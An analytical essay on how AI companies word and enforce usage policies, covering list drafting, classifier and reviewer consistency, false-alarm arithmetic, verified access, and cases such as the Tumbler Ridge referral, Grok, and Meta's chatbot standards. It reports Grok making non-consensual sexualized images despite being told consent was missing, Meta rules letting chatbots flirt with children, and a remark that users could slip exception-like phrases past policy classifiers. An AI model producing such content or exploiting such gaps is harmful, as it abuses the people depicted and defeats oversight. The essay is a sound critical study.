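Anthropic introduces nearly every list of prohibitions with the words "This includes using our products or services to". The heading is therefore the rule, and the items below it are examples. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, a help page, is more explicit and calls its examples "non-exhaustive illustrations".

Readers can learn from the list what is forbidden, but not what is allowed. For example, a radio jammer that forces drones to land may deliver neither lethal nor destructive force, so the main item on weapons might not cover it. But the heading forbids developing weapons, and a jammer could be one, so a company that makes jammers could check all six items and still not know whether the policy allows its work.

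With an open list, someone who invents a method that no item describes still violates the prohibition in the heading and can't use the omission as a defense. This is an advantage because a closed list of hacking techniques would go out of date within months.

Anthropic's eleven areas for high-risk recommendations, by contrast, are a closed list, and no recommendation outside them needs human review. A sports club could let Claude decide which members to expel without human review, because club membership is not on the list. A closed list makes it clear to the club that the requirement doesn't apply, but it also lets a company avoid the requirement by designing its product to fall just outside the eleven areas.

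### Exceptions for authorized work

Anthropic's section on computer systems permits security research on systems that users own, on systems whose owners have authorized it, or within a bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A professional tester with a signed contract can therefore work without worrying about the section's list of prohibitions. Without this exception, the section would forbid much of the work that keeps networks safe.

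A rule that depends on whether the user owns a server is clear, but applying it requires information from outside the conversation. An attacker can claim to own the server as easily as someone planning a bombing can claim to be writing a thriller.

A company can verify authorization more easily when it gives the authorization itself. Anthropic forbids users to bypass Claude's own safeguards without its prior approval, and it can check its own records for that approval. If a user claimed permission to act on someone else's server, Anthropic would have to ask for evidence, such as a file that only the server's administrator could put there. Its verification program for cybersecurity work does part of this checking before users make a request.

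### Catch-all clauses

Anthropic lists specific prohibitions concerning drugs, trafficking and intellectual property, then forbids users to "violate any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". OpenAI similarly bans "illicit activities, goods, or services". Such clauses save drafters from listing every crime, and what they prohibit changes automatically when the law does.

A clause that bans illegal uses is much less convenient for users. The law is precise in places, but few people know all of it, so the clause does badly on what Diver called accessibility. It also makes the policy differ between countries. Asking for help with an article that insults the monarch breaks the policy in a country where such insults are a crime, but not elsewhere. A developer that wants to support free expression may not intend to enforce such laws, but the clause gives it grounds to close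 the user's account.

A ban on breaking the law also doesn't cover harmful conduct that is legal. Running a network of websites falsely presented as independent is legal in many places, so Anthropic needed specific wording to forbid it. The policy is easiest to get around through harmful conduct that is legal and not listed.

Some catch-alls apply to a single subject. Anthropic's surveillance section ends by forbidding any law enforcement application that "violates or impairs" people's liberty. Every lawful arrest impairs someone's liberty, so a literal reading would bar Claude from helping with any arrest. "Violates" alone would have been narrower and probably closer to what Anthropic intended.

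OpenAI has the broadest catch-all, although it is outside the list of prohibitions. The company reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". A customer could therefore comply with all 30 items on the list and still lose access. OpenAI offers an appeal, but one is hard to write because the clause doesn't specify an offense.

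### Short rules and long ones

People may actually read short general rules, which also cover new kinds of misuse without an amendment. OpenAI's changelog gives some support to the second point. It records nine changes in 2021 and 2022, when the company regulated particular applications, and four from 2023 to October 2025. Part of the decline may reflect the product changing less.

A short policy also gives less help to someone looking for loopholes. Each qualification in a long policy, such as "without notification" or "high-yield", shows a determined user which fact to change or lie about. Details also tend to be based on the most recent incident. Anthropic says its new examples draw on patterns in influence operations, surveillance and conventional weapons, three of the seven areas of misuse covered in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). The examples describe what attackers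 did between December 2025 and August 2026, and attackers may act differently in future.

The main argument for long rules is that honest users need them more than dishonest ones do. A campaign volunteer, a penetration tester and a gun shop all work close to a prohibition and want to know whether their work is allowed before they build a business on Claude. OpenAI's short items on weapons and campaigning leave such users to guess how leniently the company will interpret its rules, which will deter the cautious but not the less scrupulous.

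Long rules also make changes visible. Rijo could report that Anthropic had dropped its ban on personalized targeting because the ban had been a separate sentence. If OpenAI decided to tolerate honest campaign leaflets, it could do so without rewording its policy, and outsiders would have no new text to compare with the old. Having many prohibitions helps only if the company applies them roughly as written.

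A longer list of prohibitions is not always more precise. Anthropic's new ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" is one of the 88 items. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) points out that the company has not given a precise threshold. Anthropic said in its announcement that ordinary frustration, criticism, dark creative themes and testing remain acceptable, but the binding policy contains none of these exceptions.

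Specific wording seems more useful where many legitimate users work close to prohibited conduct, as in security research and politics. For child sexual abuse material, which has no legitimate use for an ordinary customer, a short absolute ban loses very little. Where a company writes more, examples of permitted conduct are probably more useful than further examples of forbidden conduct. Anthropic gives such examples in its high-risk requirements, under which explaining how a treatment works needs no human review but recommending one to a patient does. With two more sentences, it could include the missing-person search and the weakened vaccine virus in its universal prohibitions as examples of permitted conduct.

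## How reviewers and classifiers apply a definition

An AI company receives too many requests for people to check each one against 88 prohibitions, so software applies most rules first and human reviewers see a small share of the cases. Both the software and the reviewers must be able to apply a definition. The definition can also change when the company turns its published policy into software, and the company then enforces a different rule from the one its customers follow.

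### From a written rule to a ban

There are usually four steps between a written prohibition and a closed account, and the wording matters in a different way at each.

- Training: the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests, using written principles or examples that someone has labeled according to a definition. The finished model does not normally look the definition up, so rewording it has little effect until the developer trains the model again.
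- Classifiers: separate programs screen conversations and can block an answer. Some learn a definition from labeled examples, and others read the policy text each time.
- Human review: reviewers examine conversations that the software has flagged, often using internal guidelines that are longer than the public policy.
- Sanctions: the company decides whether to warn the user, restrict the account or close it. The most important wording here is the standard of evidence.

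For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers and detection after the conversation. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get refusals for a broader range of cyber requests, so the same model can apply a narrow or broad definition of harm depending on the customer.

A company's own versions of a rule may contradict each other. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes how this happened at the technology company Cisco. Its definition of harassment began as three documents: a two-paragraph public description, a workbook of rulings for human labelers, and a prompt inside the classification software. They conflicted on questions such as whether criticizing a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so a customer who read the public description carefully could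 still have been wrong about what the software would flag. Cisco merged the three into one document of more than 300 lines.

### General and specific principles in training

In constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, a model reads two possible answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to score answers, and then trains the assistant to get high scores.

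*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used this method to compare two kinds of wording. One preference model learned from principles about five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with four principles for each trait. Another learned from nine versions of roughly the same principle, that an AI should do what is best for humanity. Both learned from the same questions and pairs of answers, so only the principles differed.

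The general wording did nearly as well on some traits. It did worst on an AI's insistence on having its own identity, where it led to the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On ordinary harmfulness, a version trained on a wider range of questions beat a preference model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. But the general wording worked only in the largest of the five model sizes tested.

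The identity result is probably the most relevant to usage policies. It isn't obvious that an AI with an identity of its own is bad for humanity, so the model could hardly infer a rule against it from the general principle. Usage policies contain many rules like this. OpenAI's ban on real-money gambling, for example, reflects a choice about which activities to serve, and no model could derive it from an instruction to avoid harm. A company that wants a model to follow such a rule has to state it specifically.

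General principles also leave important decisions to the model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of this research, points out that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favor some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice before release. Today's models are far more capable than those of 2023 and can presumably apply a general principle better, but their greater capability doesn't show the company which interpretation they are using.

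### How often models disagree about a rule

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how much interpretations of the same rule vary. They rewrote 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as rules and asked five open models whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one on equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%.

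Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test, since the panel would be split in about half of all cases even if each model independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time. Still, a company that enforced such a rule with one of these models would get noticeably different results if it switched to another.

The models also tended to read rules broadly. When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule gave opposite answers, all five models chose the broad reading more often on average, although a few rules produced the opposite pattern. A drafter who expects software to read a vague prohibition narrowly will therefore usually be wrong.

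Small changes in a rule's wording reduced disagreement about how to apply it. He et al. had one model judge conversations under 12 styles of legal interpretation and measured how much its answers varied, from 0 (unanimous) to 1 (evenly split). The score was 0.265 for a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and 0.027 when the rule instead said that answers must not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

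However, the revision turned a duty to do something into a ban on doing something, which may explain much of the improvement. An answer about baking bread does not oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the first version, but it clearly complies with the second. Three of the five revised rules changed in this way. Usage policies already consist mostly of bans, so models should disagree about them less than about these principles.

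The five models also generally agreed more when they all received the same instruction on how to interpret a rule, although for some rules, only a few of the instructions had this effect. A company could add a similar instruction to its policy, for example by saying whether reviewers should read exceptions narrowly.

### Classifiers that read the policy text

Since 2025, several developers have built classifiers that read a written policy and apply it to a conversation. This lets a company change the rule by editing the policy, without collecting new examples and retraining the classifier.

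More detailed wording seems to help these classifiers, mainly by making them flag less. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 Bluesky posts and gave models different amounts of policy text. The shortest version had 242 words of category definitions, and the full version had about 3,000 words, including reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. With only the names and short definitions of the categories, the models flagged far more posts than people did. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought the better open models closer to the human labels.

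*Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that presenting similar information in a different layout changed a model's accuracy, and that structured prompts worked best. A company could therefore change its enforcement by reformatting its rules, without changing what any of them mean.

Longer policies are harder to apply completely. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with a policy written for it, and asked them to list every rule violated. GPT-5.5 got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when the policy had about 16 independent rules, and in 35.3% when exceptions and conditional rules brought the total to about 29.

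The length of the policy, rather than its exceptions, could account for most of this drop. If errors are independent, both results imply that GPT-5.5 was about 96% accurate on individual rules. Exceptions still became the largest source of errors for most models. Typically, a model applied an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, despite other evidence that the exception did not apply. A dishonest user could try to exploit this by including such a phrase.

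Smaller classifiers performed much worse. The score of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which OpenAI built to read policies, fell from 38.6% to 2.0% when the exceptions and conditions were added. It scored 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant context. A company could apply a long usage policy the same way, but 88 prohibitions would require 88 checks of each conversation.

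In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the same classifier matched the correct labels for every policy it received in 46.3% of cases, and a stronger internal tool did so in 52.2%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. Its internal tool is too slow to check all content, so smaller, faster classifiers select what it checks. Even so, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning in some launches.

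A developer can train a small filter on a policy in advance instead of using a classifier that reads the policy each time. In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn written policies into scored examples, then trained filters on them. The filters ran 5 to 100 times faster than classifiers that read the policy each time. Training in advance suits a rule that rarely changes. A company that revises a definition after every new kind of misuse would have to keep retraining the filter, which would apply the old definition until each retraining finished.

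A classifier that receives the policy may not follow it. *LPG* (2026) tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting that rule from the policy, and running the classifiers again. A classifier that followed the text should have changed its verdict to safe. A small general model did so 64% of the time, or 82% when it could reason first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialized model, did so only 36% of the time. Its verdicts were apparently based partly on what it had learned harmful conversations look like, rather than on the policy. If a company narrowed its policy, such a classifier could keep blocking content the company had decided to allow.

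### Which categories people agree on

Human reviewers don't apply definitions uniformly either. Berlin and Swanda had people and models label 392 conversations from a safety benchmark, using the same long definitions. The table shows how often three raters disagreed about whether the user had harmful intent.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
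|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |

People disagreed about non-violent crime, probably because it covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs. Many filed a conversation only under a neighboring category, such as financial harm, instead of judging each category separately. This mistake matters for statistics, but less for enforcement if the company would stop the conversation under either category. The low figure for hate speech is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark has no hate speech category and most of its conversations were presumably easy to rule out.

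The long definitions also made models more consistent with each other. On a separate set of ordinary chatbot conversations, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 cases per 1,000 when they used a one-paragraph definition. With the full document, pairs of leading models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. But models can agree and still be wrong, and AI helped write these documents, which may have made them easier for other models to follow than for people.

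Other studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, compared human labels with GPT-4o's. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.66 for hate speech, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.59 for misinformation. The differences are modest, but they fit the expectation that people recognize harmful instructions more easily than misleading political claims.

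Raters can disagree even about a category that sounds technical, such as operational misuse. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges agreed closely on whether an answer about violence or extremism was a refusal, with kappa values around 0.9. For operational misuse, kappa was low on most criteria. The low values are partly because kappa can be low when nearly all cases have the same label, even if the raters usually give the same answer.

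These results suggest that different remedies suit different categories. A longer definition can settle whether copyright infringement counts as crime, but it is less likely to settle whether a political claim is misleading, because reviewers who know the rule perfectly may still disagree about the facts.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Whether a broad definition is practical depends heavily on how rare the harm is. In an invented example, a company screens 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

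| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 60 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Number of false alarms | About 100 | About 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 37.5% | 1.9% |

The broad rule wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 200, but harmless conversations are so common that about 98% of its flags are wrong. It catches 35 more harmful conversations than the narrow rule and raises about 4,900 more false alarms, or 140 for each extra catch. If each flag takes five minutes to review, reviewers would need about 13 hours for the narrow rule's flags and about 425 for the broad rule's.

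Whether 140 false alarms are too many depends on the harm and on what the company does with a flag. Blocking 140 harmless answers is acceptable when the filter targets requests that might lead to a pandemic, but not when it targets insults. Closing 140 innocent people's accounts would be hard to defend in most cases, so a company should generally use a narrower definition for banning users than for blocking answers.

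A company can also combine the two approaches by using the broad rule to select conversations for a slower, more careful check. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the false alarms. The company would end up with about 86 harmful conversations and 100 false alarms, which is better than the narrow rule alone. OpenAI similarly uses fast classifiers to choose what its slower tool reads. The combined approach works only if the second check looks at something the first one missed. If the same words cause errors in both checks, most of the false alarms will remain.

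Real systems may do worse than the invented ones. Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts harmful, a rate 270 times that in the example. Even so, only 31% to 55% of the posts flagged by the four models they tested most closely were harmful, and these models caught 58% to 67% of the harmful posts. The best of them wrongly flagged about 15 of 973 harmless posts, or 1.5%. At that rate, a million mostly harmless conversations would produce about 15,000 false alarms. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts in the sample, but it caught only 12% of the harmful ones.

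A better definition improves this tradeoff if it helps a classifier distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. Broader wording may only make the classifier flag more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) similarly reports that the written instructions developers give chatbots changed the models' overall tendency toward one response more than their ability to tell cases apart. Its labels are somewhat uncertain, since a human rater agreed with the automated ones on only 72 of 105 answers. But the result is a reason to doubt that a company can fix a poor classifier by adding stricter wording to its policy.

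### Over-blocking and verified access

Biology and cybersecurity are especially prone to over-blocking because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. A hospital's security team looks for the same flaws as a criminal group, and a vaccine laboratory studies the same virus as someone who wants to spread it.

OpenAI warned in September 2026 that the safeguards for Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and some that do not seem directly related to cybersecurity. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's usage policy, which also mentions blocks, gives a rate for these mistakes. Without one, nobody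 outside the companies can tell whether their broad definitions in these fields perform like the invented broad rule or considerably better.

In tests on social media posts, over-blocking varied a lot between tools. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on 1,000 harmless posts from news outlets, universities and similar organizations. It flagged 15.3% of them under its built-in definitions and 4.5% when given Bluesky's policy. The general model on which Llama Guard is based flagged 2.0%. A company that adopts a ready-made classifier therefore also adopts someone else's definition of harm, which it may find hard to change.

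OpenAI and Anthropic both respond to over-blocking by keeping a broad block for the public and relaxing it for professionals they have vetted. Anthropic's customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

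In the invented example, suppose four fifths of the broad rule's false alarms come from professionals who get verified access. False alarms then fall from 5,000 to 1,000 and precision rises from 1.9% to 8.7%, while the rule still catches 95 harmful conversations. This assumes none of the harmful users gets verified. Verification would also make a stolen account or a dishonest employee more dangerous, because verified accounts have weaker safeguards.

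Verification also shifts the difficulty from defining harm to deciding who counts as a professional. A university laboratory or a large security firm can easily document its work. A student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a researcher in a country with few institutions may do equally useful work but fail the eligibility criteria. Most of the remaining over-blocking affects these people, who are probably also the least able to complain effectively.

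The programs adjust what the software blocks without changing the written prohibitions. A verified laboratory may encounter fewer blocks, but Anthropic's clause on optimizing the virulence of biological agents still has no exception for vaccine research.

### From learning of a violation to suspecting one

Until November 2026, Anthropic's policy said that the company might act if it learned that a user had violated the rules. As Rijo points out, the new version lets the company act if it suspects a user may have violated them. The revision also added two milder responses, warning users and limiting their access, to the existing options of throttling, suspending and terminating access.

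Taken literally, the new standard is very low, because a company can reasonably suspect that a violation may have occurred even when it probably did not. In the invented example, 98% of the broad rule's flags are wrong, but a company could still argue that a flag is grounds for suspicion. The old wording at least implied that a violation had to have occurred.

The change is reasonable because Anthropic could almost never prove a violation that depends on intent, and waiting for proof would be reckless if the user seemed to be planning an attack. A warning also does little harm to an innocent user, so Anthropic can sensibly send one on weaker evidence than a ban would require.

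But the policy does not require stronger evidence for harsher responses, so the same suspicion that justifies a warning also permits termination. Anthropic could say that it will normally close an account only when a violation is more likely than not, and still keep its flexibility in emergencies. It already uses a different word for its most serious response, promising to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities when it "detects" such material.

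The same revision states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The previous policy said Anthropic might block outputs when inputs violated the policy, which implied that a blocked user had broken a rule. The new wording is right for a broad classifier, as long as the company doesn't treat a series of blocks as grounds for suspicion, since a security researcher without verified access could be blocked dozens of times in an ordinary week.

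### Single requests and patterns of conduct

A company that applies a rule to each request separately will miss harm that someone spreads over many innocuous requests. Broadening the rule is a poor solution, because it would have to cover the innocuous requests and would block everyone else who makes them.

A rule about patterns of conduct can stay narrow. Four thousand restaurant reviews in the voices of different customers, all from one account, are strong evidence of fraud. A rule against producing fake reviews in bulk would cover this account and almost no one else, whereas a ban on all restaurant reviews would be absurd. The extra evidence comes from the account's history, so the company can raise precision without defining harm more broadly.

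Companies can look for patterns within a conversation, across conversations, or across accounts. Cisco's definitions apply to whole conversations, because a conversation may become harmful only gradually. They also include separate labels for the user's intent and for harmful content, so a company can notice someone who keeps making harmful requests even if the model refuses them all. OpenAI has worked on safeguards that use context from several conversations. Anthropic's policy forbids users to coordinate malicious activity across accounts or to create several accounts to avoid detection.

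Searching for patterns across conversations reduces users' privacy. A company has to keep conversations long enough to compare them and link accounts that may belong to the same person. It also has to analyze the conversations of many innocent users, since it cannot know in advance which users are part of the pattern. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and a record of a year's conversations reveals much more than any one of them. Anthropic recognizes this danger in its rules for monitoring by customers, which ban tracking people without their consent but allow analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection.

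A company can reduce the intrusion by first checking information that reveals little, such as the number of similar requests from an account, and reading the conversations only if that number is unusual. It can also delete older records. Both measures make slow or varied misuse harder to find.

OpenAI limits the intrusion in another way, by expanding what its monitoring systems can access only for users it considers high risk. This spares most people, but if OpenAI identifies high-risk users mainly from individual suspicious requests, it will miss someone whose requests all look innocent.

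## Consumer cases that fell between definitions

Before the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI's monitoring picked out a dangerous account, but the company did too little about it because its rule for closing an account was separate from its rule for telling the police. In three other consumer cases from 2025 and 2026, xAI, Meta and OpenAI also had relevant rules, but the rules missed the harm or, in Meta's case, permitted it.

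### Tumbler Ridge and the test for calling the police

OpenAI's usage policy forbids using ChatGPT for threats or violence, and the company can ban anyone who does. In 2025 its threshold for contacting the police was higher. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described this threshold to Canada's AI minister as "credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm that sues OpenAI, quotes the company's wording as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

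In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account whose user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). Edelson, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that some wanted to call the Canadian police but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people and injured 27 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, it found a second account that its system for detecting banned users had missed.

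The definition failed mainly because it required the danger to be imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even if the reviewers had known the date in June, they could have concluded that the danger did not qualify. That requirement suits someone who will see the person again, such as a therapist, who can ask an angry patient again at the next appointment if the patient does not seem about to act. OpenAI applied the test while closing the account, its best source of information about whether the danger was growing.

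It is harder to say whether the threat was credible in June, because outsiders have not seen the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If the messages named a school, the reviewers misapplied the test, but if they contained only violent fantasies, the reviewers may have applied it correctly and the test was the problem.

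O'Leary described a looser test in a letter two weeks after the attack, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explained it publicly in April.

| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Credible and imminent planning" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
| Target, means and timing | The reviewers looked for planning | The user need not discuss them |
| Difficult cases | Staff reviewed the account and leaders decided | Mental health and behavioral experts help to assess them |
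| The attacker's account | Ban only | Ban and referral, according to OpenAI |

The new wording is close to the old, especially in the version Edelson quotes. OpenAI kept the word "imminent" but changed what its reviewers accept as evidence of it. Someone who read only the two short tests could not have predicted that they would produce opposite results for the same account, and so could not tell if OpenAI later became stricter again.

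O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the attack. Either the new criteria were not ready by February or OpenAI had not applied them to accounts it had already closed. A company that loosens its referral criteria could reasonably recheck recently banned accounts against them. This would take far less work than rescreening every conversation, because reviewers have already found that these accounts broke the rules.

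OpenAI also promised changes that do not depend on the wording: a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police, and that the company's post on community safety a few days later did not mention the town.

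British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy". A call in June would have given the police eight months, but it might not have been enough, because they would have had to find something in a set of conversations that they could lawfully act on, and keep paying attention to it.

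### What the looser test produced

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported users to the authorities over possible violence more than 200 times. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or which countries they went to. The number is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI has clearly not started reporting everyone who writes about violence. But it does not show whether the looser test identifies more people who are dangerous or only leads to more reports.

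Some details of two individual cases are public. In March 2026 a Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her in the parking lot of a sports facility. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that he pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. His lawyer said he did not own the guns he had claimed to have. The referral looks like a good one, but it is poor evidence for the new test because he gave a target, a place and a deadline, so his threat would probably have met the old test too.

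OpenAI cited a Brazilian case as an example of referrals disrupting violent plots. The police accused a farmer of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that he spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

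The denial does not show that the referral was wrong, and a credible threat to a child justifies quick action. The argument about the missing replies is stronger. If ChatGPT suggested a scenario and the man went along with it, his messages would mean something different than if he had written them unprompted. A looser test makes this context more important, because the user may not have spelled out a plan. OpenAI could include both sides of the conversation in every referral.

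On October 30, OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from reconstructing past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Because this narrow rule covers content and ignores intent, nobody can get around it by claiming to be a novelist, but it will also block criminologists. When someone seems fixated on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the conversation, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A pause is a step between doing nothing and calling the police, although it would not have warned anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

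### Grok and the word "pornographic"

xAI's usage policy forbids users to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and to sexualize children. It also contains the general instruction not to harm people. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has an account on the social network X, where anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to edit it.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress women in photographs the women had posted of themselves. Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes on January 2 and counted 102 attempts to put people in bikinis. Grok fully complied with at least 21 and partly complied with seven more. Some users asked for transparent fabric, and in one case Grok covered a woman in oil. The results appeared publicly, often directly under the original photograph.

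The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group counted any realistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and did not separate edited photographs of real people from images Grok generated from scratch. Its total therefore includes some pictures that harmed nobody. A count using xAI's word "pornographic" would have been much lower but would have left out most of what the women complained about.

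The harm came from a stranger making a picture of a woman in a bikini without her consent and showing it to everyone who read her post. Such a picture is not pornographic in the ordinary sense, and millions of people post similar pictures of themselves. xAI's term, "pornographic", describes how explicit an image is, so it is badly suited to a harm that depends on consent and humiliation. It also would not cover a picture of a fully clothed woman if a user had told Grok to show her kneeling, bruised or wearing a swastika.

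This explains only part of the affair. The policy already banned sexualizing children, whether or not the image was pornographic, and Grok produced such images anyway, so the wording was adequate for children but enforcement failed. The general rule against harming people arguably covered the adults too. But these rules are for users, and here the company's own product made and published each image. Banning the user who requested an image would have been slow, and the image would already have been online.

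On January 9, X limited the public editing feature to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this made an abusive feature a premium one. On January 14, X announced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for subscribers. X presumably meant edits that put people in such clothing, though the wording could be read as covering only photographs of people already wearing it. The new wording refers to clothing rather than pornography, and software can recognize clothing much more easily.

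It did not work reliably at first. Reuters later had nine reporters submit fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and tell Grok that the people pictured had not consented to the edits. In some requests, the reporters also said they wanted to humiliate the person. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in one round and 29 of 43 in another, so telling it that consent was missing often did not prevent the edits.

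In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and both restored access within about a month, after X promised safeguards. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26 under the EU's law on online platforms. The same month, California's attorney general began an investigation and then ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing non-consensual sexual images, and Britain brought forward an offense of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. The national blocks had the quickest visible result, probably because nobody had to settle what counts as pornographic, but they also cut off every legitimate user in the two countries.

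### Meta's list of acceptable replies

Meta had much more detailed rules than xAI, but kept them private. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta confirmed its authenticity. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

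The standards labeled examples acceptable or unacceptable. They allowed a chatbot to engage a child in conversations that are "romantic or sensual" and to praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old in romantic terms, but not to describe a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. Under the standards, acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal or even preferable.

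These rules were unusually precise. Two reviewers reading the same reply would mostly have agreed on whether it was allowed, so the rules would have done well on what Diver called transparency. But they were badly wrong about what to allow. The age limit was also a problem, because protecting children under 13 from sexual descriptions suggests that older children do not have the same protection.

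The standards would have been safer if they had not mentioned romance. A contractor who saw a chatbot flirting with a child could then have marked the reply as harmful under a general ban on sexualizing children, but the example permitting such replies removed that option. Meta's spokesman said the company's policies prohibited sexualized content about children, and that the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with those policies. That may be true, but a contractor with hundreds of replies to label will follow the example that matches the case rather than a general policy that seems to contradict it.

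Meta deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. Later that month it said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. Business Insider then reported on revised guidelines for contractors that forbade romantic roleplay with minors. In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its AI characters while it built a new version.

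Examples of permitted conduct are still useful, but an incorrect one does more damage than a missing one, because everyone who applies the policy can rely on it. Publishing the examples is probably the best protection. Several departments at Meta read these examples without stopping them, and Meta removed them once a journalist asked about them. A company could publish its examples on romance and children without helping anyone do harm, though it could not safely publish its examples on explosives.

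### Self-harm and the Raine lawsuit

An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policy prohibited people from using its services to harm themselves, and gave promoting suicide or self-harm as an example. The current version prohibits using the services for the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Both versions address the user, as does the rest of the policy.

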